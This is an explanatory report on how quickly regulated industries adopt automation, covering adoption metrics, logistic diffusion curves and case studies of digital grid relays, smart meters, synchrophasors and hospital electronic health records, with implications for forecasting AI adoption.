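# How fast regulated industries adopt automation, and what that predicts for AI

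## What counts as adoption, and how is its speed measured?

Power companies, hospitals, railways, airlines, nuclear plants and banks belong to regulated industries, in which a public authority approves equipment, licenses practitioners, sets prices or payments, or supervises conduct. Over the past century, these industries have automated a good deal of work with technologies such as automatic signals, autopilots, computerised control rooms and electronic records. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they have also begun to use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Observers disagree about how fast it will spread in these industries.

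Researchers disagree about how fast AI is spreading. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), the AI company Anthropic's study of usage, describes "unprecedented adoption speed" and cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of US employees used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from the research group Epoch AI, says AI has spread faster than most technologies in history. By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations adapt slowly whatever the software can do, and that safety-critical work is slowest of all. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal or insurance risk, and most still ran on simple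 regression models, a decades-old technique.

Much of this disagreement is about units. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, and note that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours because most people used it rarely. Both figures can be right, since the first is a share of people and the second is a share of work hours. A forecaster who wants to know when hospitals will let software read scans unaided needs a different measure.

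Adoption is the decision of one organisation or person to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time.

### Five ways regulation acts

"Regulation" covers several pressures on a company considering a new system, some of which encourage the purchase while others discourage it.

The most familiar form of regulation is approval before use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices before anyone may sell them, and aviation and nuclear authorities certify equipment in a similar way. Most of the delay therefore comes before the first sale. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists FDA supervision and the European Union's AI Act among the limits on how fast AI is adopted. It also gives an example of why authorities want evidence first. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, had a tool for predicting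 sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly depended on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

A mandate, a legal duty to adopt a technology by a deadline, has the opposite effect. US limits on exhaust emissions worked much like a mandate in the 1970s. To meet them, carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars from the 1975 model year, whether or not buyers wanted them.

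Under price or rate control, an authority decides what a company may charge. A US state utility commission, for example, typically lets a power company recover approved spending from its customers and earn a return on approved capital investment. Buying a control system is therefore fairly safe if the commission approves the spending, but shareholders may have to pay for it if the commission doesn't.

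Payment rules matter most in health care. Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65, decides which services it pays for and how much it pays. A device can be fully approved and still sell badly because nobody pays the hospital for using it.

Licensing with liability applies to individuals. A doctor, pilot or reactor operator can lose their personal licence, and a doctor can also be sued for malpractice. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, lists malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation as overlapping guardrails on how doctors use AI. This kind of liability seldom stops anyone from buying software, but it affects how much they rely on it afterwards, which a count of buyers doesn't measure.

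### The S-curve and the 10–90 time

The share of eventual users who have a technology, plotted against time, usually forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off over a long period. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo trace the measurement of such curves to the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied the spread of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest in 1957. Edwin Mansfield followed in 1961 with a study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads.

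Economists explain the S-shaped adoption curve in two main ways. In "epidemic" models, non-users learn from users, so growth is fastest when there are plenty of both. In "rank" models, organisations differ in size, skills and costs, and each one buys when its gain exceeds the price. Many organisations have gains near the middle of the range, so adoption is fastest when the falling price reaches that level. The difference matters under regulation because a mandate or a new payment rule changes the gain for every organisation at once, without any of them having to learn from existing users.

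The standard equation for the curve is the logistic:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t, t0 is the year in which the share reaches 50%, and b is the steepness. The usual summary of speed is the 10–90 time, the years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users or units. When F is 0.1, the denominator is 10, so exp(−b(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − (ln 9)/b. When F is 0.9, the exponential is 1/9 and t = t0 + (ln 9)/b. The 10–90 time is the difference, 2(ln 9)/b, or about 4.39/b. It is about ten years when b is 0.44 a year and about forty years when b is 0.11.

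In *Time for a Change*, Grübler (1996) fitted curves of this kind to American infrastructure. Canals took 31 years to go from 10% to 90% of their greatest extent, railways 55 and surfaced roads 64. He also points out that growth from 1% to 50% takes about as long as growth from 10% to 90%. A technology with a 10–90 time of twenty years therefore takes about 21 years to go from 1% of its eventual users to half of them, and for much of that time it has so few users that it looks like a failure.

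Two observations are enough to estimate b. Rearranging the equation gives

ln(F / (1 − F)) = b(t − t0)

so the quantity on the left, the log-odds, rises in a straight line with slope b. Suppose, to invent a case, that 20% of hospitals had some device in 2010 and 60% had it in 2016. The log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. They rose by 1.79 in six years, so b is about 0.30 a year and the 10–90 time is 4.39/0.30, a little under 15 years.

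That answer assumes that every hospital will eventually have the device. If only 80% ever will, the two observations become 25% and 75% of eventual users, b rises to 0.37, and the 10–90 time drops to 12 years. The ceiling on adoption is a guess until the curve has visibly begun to flatten, and early in a diffusion that guess can affect the result as much as the data do.

The logistic curve has two other limits. First, it never reaches zero, so it doesn't give a starting date. The early wait needs a separate measure, the take-off lag, which is the number of years from first commercial sale (or from legal approval, where the law forbids earlier use) to 10% adoption. Two technologies with the same 10–90 time can differ by decades in take-off lag. Second, the curve suits shares better than quantities. The share of hospitals using a technology cannot pass 100%, but hours of use per doctor can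 keep growing long after every hospital has signed a contract. Fink and colleagues report earlier work on many countries in which the logistic fitted poorly once researchers measured how intensively each adopter used a technology.

### Five quantities that go by the name of adoption

Published adoption rates mix at least five quantities: any use by an organisation, use by its staff, share of purchases, share of the installed base, and depth of use. For AI, the measures already differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm whose executives reported using AI.

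Firm size accounts for part of the spread. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers and are the heaviest users of AI. Weighting by employment therefore gives a higher figure than counting firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) weighted the Census Bureau's survey of firms by employment for almost the same months, and the figure rose from 18% to only 32%. So firm size probably explains less of the difference between 18% and 78% than the considerable share Allen attributes to it. Most of the remaining gap must come from who answered, how the question was worded and which firms took part.

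Changing the wording of a survey question can affect measured adoption more than a year of real change. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began to ask about "any of its business functions", which added marketing, accounting and administration. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17% without a surge in actual use. Fitting the logistic to those two readings as if they were one series, a month apart, would give a 10–90 time of seven months. When the programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), he left a gap at the change and labelled it "Series not comparable".

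With physical equipment, the most common confusion is between a year's purchases and the installed base, which is all the equipment in service at a given date. Suppose that a type of equipment lasts 30 years, that owners replace an equal share of it every year, and that they all switch to a new design on the same day. The new design's share of purchases jumps from zero to 100%, but its share of the installed base passes 10% after three years and 90% after 27. That is a 10–90 time of 24 years, even though no buyer delayed. A power company can buy only digital relays, the microprocessor devices that detect faults on the grid and trip circuit breakers, and still depend mostly on older relays for a long time.

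Grübler estimates that catalytic converters took twelve years to spread from 10% to 90% of the American car fleet, the same time cars had taken to displace horses half a century before. He attributes the match to the working lives of horses and cars, both ten to twelve years. Emission rules could determine what went into new cars, but converters could spread through the fleet only as old cars wore out.

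Depth of use is how much of the relevant work organisations do with a technology they have. In Allen's figures, 41% of American workers had used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the week before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It found that 69% of the firms actively used AI, and that more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) builds adoption indexes for individual tasks from a survey of what workers use the tools for.

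In regulated work, adoption most needs to be measured task by task. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer if measured by hours of use, which would reverse the usual ranking. This remains a conjecture because they lack data on hours of use for the personal computer.

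### Delegated authority

Delegated authority is the extent to which a system may act without a person approving each action. At the lowest level, a system offers advice that a person can follow or ignore. At higher levels, it prepares an action and waits for consent, or goes ahead unless someone objects. At the highest level, it acts alone. Delegated authority is separate from the five measures above, because a technology can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, a relay trips a breaker without anyone's consent, but it may do almost nothing else. Every clerk in a bank may consult a chatbot all day even though it has no authority to move money.

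Statistics on AI use rarely measure where that use falls on this scale. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, but cautions that use is not automatically evidence of delegated agency. Anthropic has come closest to tracking delegation over time. Appel and colleagues sorted conversations with its chatbot Claude by how people worked with it, and found that the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Anthropic (2026) made the degree of autonomy a separate dimension in its January 2026 report. These figures describe how people phrase their requests. A lawyer who asks Claude for a whole draft and then checks every line keeps authority over the work, but the conversation log would look the same if the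 lawyer had checked nothing.

### When the clock starts

Measuring speed also requires a starting date, and there are usually several to choose from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts from the first mass-market product, which for AI it takes to be ChatGPT. By that measure, AI has spread faster in the United States than both the personal computer and the internet did. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the first usable product instead. They date the computer from the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, the internet from its commercial opening in 1995, and AI from the language model GPT-2, released in February 2019.

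By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their job. That was three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, or seven years after GPT-2. Internet use at work had reached 42% by 2001, six years after the internet opened to commercial use, so AI has spread faster than the internet if counted from ChatGPT, but at about the same pace if counted from GPT-2. AI has spread faster than computers from either date, since computers took from 1977 to 1993 to reach 46% of workers. Counting from GPT-2 is debatable because hardly any office worker could have done much with it, though nearly the same is true of the computers of 1977.

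In a regulated industry there can be a long gap between invention and first sale, and legal approval is another possible starting date for measuring adoption. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, and Grübler dates the first commercial nuclear electricity in the United States, from Shippingport in Pennsylvania, to 1958. Gaps of fifteen to forty years between the first demonstration and the first practical use were typical of the several hundred innovations he cites. Counting from approval is reasonable when forecasting the spread of a device already on the market. It can't show whether the approval process slows adoption, because it leaves out the time the authority took to approve.

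Figures that measure different stages of a technology's spread can also match by coincidence. Fink and colleagues find an average "adoption lag" of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries, measured from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. Grübler's larger American sample also has a mean diffusion time of 41 years, but that is the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its spread within the country.

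### Reference classes and base rates

To forecast from history, one chooses a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one, and finds the base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in those cases. In Grübler's data, the base rate depended heavily on which cases were included. The mean 10–90 time was 57.5 years in 117 American cases that he and his colleagues had studied themselves. When he added well-documented cases from other researchers, for a total of 265, the mean fell to 41 years. The most common values in the larger set were between 15 and 30 years, and the standard deviation was 42 years, about as large as the mean, so a forecaster who knew only that a technology belonged to this class could say very little about its speed.

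A narrower class of past cases should give a tighter range of adoption speeds, provided those cases resemble the new one in whatever determines how fast it is adopted. Epoch AI drew its comparison from a chart of household technologies, mostly consumer electronics. These may be a fair guide to how fast people adopt chatbots at home, but they are a poor guide to adoption in control rooms and operating theatres, because a family doesn't need an operating licence to run a refrigerator or a utility commission's approval to replace it.

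Any such class is also biased toward technologies that succeeded. Grübler observes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of nonstarters, citing the more than one thousand patents that American inventors took out in the nineteenth century on devices to catch sparks from steam locomotives. None solved the problem, which went away when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. Failures like these have no 10–90 time, so they never enter the average. A base rate for speed therefore estimates only how long a technology will take if it spreads, and estimating the chance that it spreads at all requires a separate base rate.

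## How fast did electric utilities computerise the grid?

Electric utilities have spent about half a century moving control of the grid from mechanical devices to computers. The fullest records of this change cover protective relays in North America. A relay measures the current and voltage on a power line or machine. When the readings indicate a fault, such as a fallen wire, it signals a circuit breaker to open and cut off the power. Relays can act within one or two cycles of the alternating current, or 16 to 32 milliseconds, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2020 Smart Grid System Report* (2022).

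Operators could not approve each action quickly enough, so utilities let relays trip breakers on their own long before any relay contained a computer. Digital relays later took over this job from the older relays.

### From springs and discs to microprocessors

In a typical electromechanical relay, current passes through a coil, and the coil's magnetic field turns a metal disc against a spring. If the current is large enough, the disc overcomes the spring and closes a contact, which trips the breaker. Engineers set the threshold by hand. A digital relay instead samples the voltage and current several times in each cycle and calculates whether to trip. One common calculation is

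Z = V / I

where V is the voltage at the relay, I is the current, and Z is the impedance between the relay and the fault. A line's impedance grows with its length, so a low Z means that the fault is close, on the stretch of line that the relay protects. Some electromechanical relays made the same comparison by balancing one force against another. However, they had no way to store the result, whereas a computer can record Z and convert it into a distance, so that repair crews know where to look.

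The first computer relay to protect a transmission line, Prodar 70, went into service in February 1971 at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation in California. George Rockefeller of Westinghouse led the project, and Udren, who helped develop the relay, describes it in *Digital Protection*. It filled a closet-sized cabinet and ran on a type of minicomputer built to control gas turbines. PG&E connected it in parallel with the line's electromechanical relays. Over six years it tripped for every fault on its line, and its only unwanted trips came after a technician reversed its input wiring. PG&E took it out of service in 1977 because the company had learned what it wanted to know from the trial.

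Utilities still had no digital relay to buy. Udren attributes the delay to the state of computing. Prodar 70 processed twelve sets of samples per cycle on an expensive minicomputer, and the first microprocessors were too weak to do this. Around 1980 the engineer Edmund Schweitzer devised calculations that needed only four samples per cycle, which a cheap microprocessor could handle. *Our History*, published by SEL, the company he founded, dates his first microprocessor relay to 1982 and the first sale to 1984, when Otter Tail Power of Minnesota bought three. Udren dates the first commercial success to about 1986. The technology therefore took 13 to 15 years to get from a working installation to the market, and a take-off lag counted from the first sale excludes that period.

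Besides locating faults, digital relays recorded what happened before and after each trip and monitored their own electronics, which removed most of the need for periodic testing. Udren estimated that by 2013 a sophisticated digital relay cost between 2% and 4% of what a less capable electromechanical panel had cost in 1970, after inflation. But engineers had to manage thousands of settings per relay and replace the hardware more often.

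### How much of the installed base is digital?

Most of the figures come from the Newton-Evans Research Company, a Maryland firm that surveys utilities and sells the results, largely to equipment makers. Its president, Newton, reported on the 2006 survey of 112 North American utilities in *Highlights From The North American Study of Electric Power Utilities Protection*. The digital share of installed relays ranged from 31% for bus differential relays, which protect the junctions where lines meet in a substation, to 65% for relays on small generators. The digital share of planned purchases was higher, from 82% for bus differential relays to 98% for relays on motors.

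Later summaries give less detail. The trade magazine T&D World, summarising Newton-Evans's next publication, reported that nearly 60% of generator relays and more than half of transmission line relays in North America were digital. Its summary of the 2009 survey gave the digital share of both types as "more than 50%". Two years of almost entirely digital purchasing should have raised the share by several points, so either the later summary was worded more loosely or the sample had changed.

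The Department of Energy's consultants got much lower figures by interviewing utilities for its reports to Congress on the "smart grid", meaning a grid with digital measurement and control. They interviewed 21 utilities for the department's *Smart Grid System Report* (2009) and found that 20% of relays used microprocessors. Balducci, Weimar and Kirkham interviewed 30 utilities for the *Smart Grid Status and Metrics Report* (2014) and found that the share was 41.5% in 2012.

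| Year of survey or report | Source | Digital share of installed relays |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Newton | 31% to 65%, depending on type |
| 2007 | T&D World | nearly 60% (generators), over 50% (transmission lines) |
| 2009 | U.S. Department of Energy | 20% |
| 2009 | T&D World | over 50% (generators and transmission lines) |
| 2010 | Balducci and colleagues | 13.4% |
| 2012 | Balducci and colleagues | 41.5% |

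The interview figures can't be a true time series. They imply that the digital share fell by a third and then tripled within two years. The electromechanical share would have risen from 46.4% in 2010 to 58.4% in 2012, although utilities were buying very few such relays. The digital and electromechanical shares for 2010 also add up to only 60%. With 21 or 30 respondents out of nearly 2,800 American distribution utilities, replacing one or two large companies in the sample can change the result a lot.

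Newton's sample is better but not random. The 112 utilities served more than 30% of North American electricity customers, but they chose to answer a long technical questionnaire, and utilities with active modernisation programmes may have been more likely to do so.

The way people count relays may explain some of the remaining gap, because one digital relay can replace a whole panel of older ones. Suppose that eight electromechanical relays protect each line, that one digital relay replaces all eight, and that a utility has converted half of its lines. Only one relay in nine, or 11%, is then digital, even though digital relays protect half of the lines. Newton asked about each type of relay separately, which probably reduces this distortion. The Newton-Evans figures are therefore the better guide to how far utilities had computerised protection. They put the halfway point for generators and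 transmission lines around 2006 to 2009, 22 to 25 years after Otter Tail bought its three relays.

### The replacement arithmetic

Newton's two sets of figures, for purchases and for the installed base, differ mainly because relays last so long. If every relay lasts L years and the number of relays stays constant, the digital share of the installed base, S, is the average digital share of purchases, p, over the past L years:

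S(t) = (1/L) × ∫ p(u) du, taken from t − L to t

If equipment lasts 30 years and utilities switch all their purchases to digital at once, S rises by 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points, a year. As in the earlier example, it reaches 10% after three years and takes another 24 years to reach 90%.

Real buyers switch gradually. If the digital share of purchases climbs steadily from zero to 100% over ten years, the installed base passes 10% after about 7.7 years and 90% after about 32.3. The 10–90 time hardly changes, at 24.5 years, but the take-off lag more than doubles. Even if buyers take twenty years to switch, the 10–90 time is only 28 years. So gradual switching mostly delays the start of the diffusion, and the life of the equipment determines how long the rest takes.

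The formula also gives a rough idea of when utilities switched to buying digital relays. For small generators, the 65% digital share in 2006 is equivalent to 19.5 years of all-digital purchasing. That is the share they would have reached if every buyer had switched in about 1987, only three years after the first sale. For bus differential relays, the 31% share is equivalent to a switch in about 1997, 13 years after the first sale, and in 2006 utilities still planned to buy some electromechanical relays for that job.

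Later surveys support the assumption of a 30-year life. The trade website Digital Substation reported that some respondents to Newton-Evans's 2016 survey put the useful life of a relay at nearly 30 years, and that some electromechanical relays had been working since the 1960s. Newton's *A Researcher's Perspective on the North American Protective Relay Marketplace* describes a 2019 survey in which 55 utilities estimated that, on average, 44% of their relays had been in service for more than 15 years. The other 56% had therefore been installed at about 3.7 percentage points a year, close to the 3.3 that a 30-year life implies. If 82% to 98% of those newer relays were digital, as in the purchasing plans of 2006, then digital relays installed since 2004 made up about half of the installed base by 2019. Utilities also had digital relays from before 2004.

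These ages were best guesses, and they too depended on who answered. In 2016, 55% of respondents had owned most of their relays for more than 15 years. By 2019 the figure was 35%, a faster drop than ordinary replacement could produce. A different mix of respondents could account for much of it, because in 2019 older relays made up an average of 25% of relays at American cooperatives (utilities owned by their customers) and 61% at Canadian utilities.

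The 24-year minimum applies only if owners wait for equipment to wear out. They can move faster by scrapping working relays or building many new substations. The next change of relay technology could also be faster, because digital relays become obsolete sooner than electromechanical ones. If digital relays last 15 years, the same arithmetic gives a 10–90 time of 12 years.

### SCADA and the automation of substations

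Relays protect the grid locally, while operators run it from control rooms through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A terminal in each substation collects readings from meters, sensors and breakers and sends them to the control room. Operators can send back commands to open or close a breaker. Utilities were running such systems on central computers in the 1960s, well before they could buy a digital relay.

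SCADA spread first on the transmission system, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances, and later on the distribution system, which carries power from local substations to customers. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, utilities had begun to put digital equipment on the distribution system by the mid-1990s, and at first information mostly flowed one way, from the field to the control room. The business case for automating transmission is stronger because there are fewer lines and each failure can affect far more people.

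In 2005, about 70% of American utilities had extended SCADA to substations, but feeder automation had reached only about 20%. By 2008, according to another Newton-Evans survey reported by the U.S. Department of Energy, almost all utilities with more than 25,000 customers had SCADA or a similar energy management system for their control rooms. Only about 17% had a distribution management system, the equivalent software for running local networks.

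Those figures count every utility that had any such system, even one with SCADA in only one substation out of ten. The share of substations with automation was much lower, at 28% in the Department's interviews and about 31% in its summary of the evidence.

The next two rounds of interviews found automation in 47.7% and then 85.7% of substations. The earlier figure is from the U.S. Department of Energy's *2010 Smart Grid System Report* (2012), and the later one, for about 2012, is from Balducci and colleagues. An increase is plausible, since federal grants were paying for thousands of substation monitors at the time, but 38 points in two years is implausibly large, and it comes from the same interviews that produced the erratic relay counts. Without a better series, the safest conclusion is that most large utilities had SCADA by the mid-2000s and that automation of their substations was still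 incomplete several years later.

Engineers' caution accounts for some of the delay. New equipment has to work with equipment installed over decades, and the U.S. Department of Energy estimates that utilities can take more than ten years to test, demonstrate and deploy a new system. This is in addition to the time it takes to replace old equipment, and it explains why a technology can be on sale for years before utilities order it in quantity.

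### Smart meters and the 2009 stimulus

Utilities installed smart meters faster than they had replaced relays. A smart meter records a customer's electricity use at least every hour and exchanges data with the utility. The United States had about 0.9 million smart meters in 2006, 6.7 million in 2008 and 16 million in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Balducci and colleagues report 36 million in 2012, or 24.2% of all American electricity meters, though they date the 6.7 million figure to 2007. Based on these figures, smart meters passed 10% of all meters in about 2010.

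Unlike relays, meters are easy to replace in bulk. A utility can change them street by street without waiting for the old ones to fail or interrupting a transmission line, and it soon starts to save money on meter reading. Across fifteen projects with a total of 3.5 million smart meters, the reported savings on meter operations ranged from 13% to 77%.

The federal government also helped pay for many of the meters. The 2009 stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, provided $3.4 billion for smart grid investment grants, and recipients had to cover at least half the cost of each project. By September 2012, projects with stimulus funding had installed 12.1 million smart meters, equal to about 41% of the increase from the earlier count of 6.7 million.

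Some utilities would have bought the meters anyway, so the grants caused fewer purchases than that share suggests, unless they also encouraged other utilities to buy. Strong (2017), in *The Early Diffusion of Smart Meters in the US Electric Power Industry*, found that policy support significantly raised adoption, but that each utility's characteristics and some combination of learning, falling costs and technical standards also mattered. He also judged some of the support premature, because the meters' costs and benefits turned out to be more uncertain than people first thought.

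Utilities were also recovering more of their smart grid investment through the rates they charged customers. The average was 59.8% among those Balducci and colleagues interviewed, compared with 23.5% in the 2010 report and 8.1% in the 2009 one. These averages come from the same small samples as the relay counts, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Fitting the logistic curve to the meter counts for 2010 and 2012 gives a 10–90 time of about nine years, if every customer eventually gets a smart meter. But two years of heavy subsidy are a poor basis for projecting the rest of the curve, and growth was already slower than forecast. In 2009, the U.S. Department of Energy cited a projection, which did not account for the stimulus, that utilities would add about 52 million smart meters by 2012. They added about 29 million, even with the grants.

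Utilities took even longer to make full use of smart meters than to install them. A main argument for the meters was that utilities could charge more when demand was high, to persuade customers to use less power at those times. In 2010, when the country had 16 million smart meters, only about 1.1 million customers had signed up for rates that varied by time of day. When stimulus projects offered time-based rates to more than three million customers, nearly 278,000 enrolled, or roughly one in eleven.

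### Synchrophasors

Stimulus money had an even larger effect on synchrophasors, which are measurements of voltage and current with precise time stamps. Phasor measurement units take these measurements using satellite clocks, so engineers can compare conditions at distant points on the grid at the same instant. The units take 30 to 120 measurements a second, at least 100 times as many as ordinary SCADA, and can reveal oscillations that SCADA misses. Udren recounts that engineers at American Electric Power conceived the idea in the 1970s while developing their own computer relay.

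Three decades later, few utilities used it. In Newton's 2006 survey, 59% of respondents neither used wide-area measurement systems, the category that includes synchrophasors, nor planned to. The United States had 140 networked units in 2009 and 166 in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. By December 2013 it had nearly 1,700, twelve times the 2009 number, and by 2017 North America had more than 2,500. The stimulus programme supported over 1,380 of them.

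That exceeded the 500 to 1,300 units that two earlier studies had estimated were needed to monitor the grid adequately. Even so, in 2022 the U.S. Department of Energy described the units as still in limited use. Operators used the data mainly to analyse disturbances afterwards and, to a lesser degree, to run the grid in real time.

Many more utilities had synchrophasor capability than used it. By 2009, SEL had shipped more than 100,000 relays with built-in synchrophasor functions, but only 140 networked units were operating in the United States. SEL also sells to other countries and industries, but the gap is too wide for those sales to explain all of it. Using the function required communication links, data storage, software and staff who could interpret the results, none of which came with the relay.

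Udren expected utilities eventually to use synchrophasors to control the grid as well as monitor it, with automatic systems responding across a wide area within milliseconds. In 2013 this was still mostly a research topic. A conventional relay decides whether to disconnect one line or machine, and utilities had a century of experience with that decision. They would have to give much broader authority to a system that acted on data from a whole region, and a mistake could affect far more customers.

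### Technologies that stalled

Some digital technologies barely spread, even when they were cheap. One is dynamic line rating, which uses sensors and weather data to calculate how much current a transmission line can safely carry at a given moment. Operators normally use fixed limits that assume hot, still weather, so a line often has spare capacity that they can't use. American Electric Power studied one line on which a $500,000 system could save more than $4 million a year in congestion costs, the extra cost of running more expensive power plants when the grid can't carry enough power from cheaper ones. A conventional upgrade would have cost between $22 million and $176 million.

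Utilities interviewed for the U.S. Department of Energy's first two smart grid reports used dynamic ratings on only about 0.5% to 0.6% of their transmission lines. A decade later, most projects were still pilots or demonstrations. The department partly blames regulation, which gives transmission owners little incentive to carry more power over existing lines or reduce congestion. Operators also worried that overestimating a line's rating could cause a failure, and the first generation of equipment was hard to install.

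Another obstacle was that manufacturers of digital relays had each developed their own way of sending data, so equipment from different companies often couldn't communicate without custom work. In the mid-1990s, North American and European engineers began work on a common standard, IEC 61850. It defines how devices exchange messages and label data, so engineers can configure a whole substation with much less wiring and manual programming.

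In 2006, seven of the utilities that Newton surveyed had adopted IEC 61850 and another 17 planned to, together about 22% of those that answered. The other 86 did not expect to adopt it. The most common reason, given by 37, was that they would keep the protocols they already had. Another 24 thought the advantages were "not that great", and 20 believed that some suppliers had not implemented the standard.

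The results were almost the same ten years later. Digital Substation reported that 17 of the 79 respondents to Newton-Evans's 2016 survey used the standard in at least one area, while about 80% neither used it nor planned to in any. The samples differ, but there is no sign that the 2006 plans led to widespread adoption.

Udren attributes the slow progress in North America to how utilities there buy equipment. Elsewhere, utilities often order a complete substation from one supplier, and that supplier makes all the parts work together. North American utilities prefer to combine products from several suppliers, and they found that devices built to the same standard implemented its details differently. They also had a workable alternative, DNP3, an older and simpler protocol that many suppliers already supported. In 2019, 89% of the utilities in Newton's survey still used DNP3 for SCADA.

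## How fast did hospitals and doctors adopt electronic health records?

American hospitals replaced paper charts with electronic health records (EHRs) in about eight years, a third of the time it would take to replace relays as they wear out. The 2009 stimulus law, which also subsidised smart meters, paid hospitals and doctors to switch.

An EHR stores a patient's history, medication list, test results and doctors' notes. Staff also use it to order drugs, scans and lab tests, and it can warn them when a new drug conflicts with an allergy or another drug. Unlike a paper chart, it can be open in several places at once.

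### Why hospitals stayed on paper

Researchers and computer companies built the first computerised patient records in the 1960s and early 1970s. In 2008, fewer than one in ten American hospitals had even a basic electronic health record, so the take-off lag was more than 35 years.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*, from April 2009, listed the main barriers to adoption as high costs, weak financial incentives and a lack of interoperability (the ability of different systems to exchange records). The incentives were weak partly because the buyer didn't receive all the savings. If an EHR prevents a duplicate blood test, the insurer saves money, but a hospital that charges for each test loses income. Poor interoperability also made each system less useful, because a hospital with an EHR still received paper records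 from other providers.

### The adoption figures

The federal health IT office, which has published under the names ONC and ASTP, has tracked EHR adoption by hospitals since 2008 through a survey by the American Hospital Association. Its main measure was the "basic" EHR, a system with ten functions, including medication lists, doctors' notes and viewing of test results. A hospital counted as having a basic EHR if at least one of its clinical units used each function. A "certified" EHR meets federal technical standards, and a hospital counted as possessing one if it had the legal right to use it.

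The table's hospital figures through 2015 come from ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), and the figures for doctors come from ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption*. The later figures come from ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) and its 2026 update on office-based physicians.

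| Year | Hospitals with a basic EHR | Hospitals with a certified EHR | Office-based doctors with any EHR | Office-based doctors with a basic EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4% | – | 42.0% | 16.9% |
| 2009 | 12.2% | – | 48.3% | 21.8% |
| 2010 | 15.6% | – | 51.0% | 27.9% |
| 2011 | 27.6% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 33.9% |
| 2012 | 44.4% | 85.2% | 71.8% | 39.6% |
| 2013 | 59.4% | 94.0% | 78.4% | 48.1% |
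| 2014 | 75.5% | 96.9% | 82.8% | 50.5% |
| 2015 | 83.8% | 96.0% | 86.9% | 53.9% |
| 2018 | 98% | 99% | 90% | – |
| 2024 | – | 99% | 95% | – |

The share of hospitals with a basic EHR passed 10% in 2008 or 2009. It was 88% in 2016 and 98% in 2018, so it passed 90% between those years. The rise from 10% to 90% therefore took about eight years, an estimate that requires no curve-fitting.

Adoption sped up sharply after 2010. A logistic curve through the 2008 and 2010 figures takes 15 years to rise from 10% to 90% adoption, while the curve through the 2010 and 2015 figures takes less than seven. Payments to hospitals began in 2011.

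The survey is fairly good evidence. About 56% of hospitals responded in 2015, and the office weighted the answers to correct for differences between those that responded and those that didn't. It also counted unanswered questions as missing functions, which would, if anything, understate adoption. Small and rural hospitals were three or four percentage points behind the average by 2015.

The 9% figure for 2008 depends heavily on how a basic EHR is defined. According to ONC, 7% of hospitals that year said their records were fully electronic and another 69% said partly electronic, so about three-quarters already kept some records on computers. Much of the later growth in adoption came from filling gaps in those systems, which is easier than starting from paper.

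Doctors in private offices started earlier than hospitals but moved more slowly. HIT Consultant, a trade site, reports that 18% had some kind of EHR in 2001, and the share first reached 90% in 2018. Going from 10% to 90% therefore took them more than 17 years. Having "any EHR" is also a low bar, since it includes systems that are only partly electronic.

A change of definition can look like growth, as in the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. The share of doctors with a certified EHR rose from 74% in 2014 to 77% in 2016. A chart by the health IT office's staff in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) shows it rising from 51% to 77%, because the 2014 figure is the share with a basic EHR.

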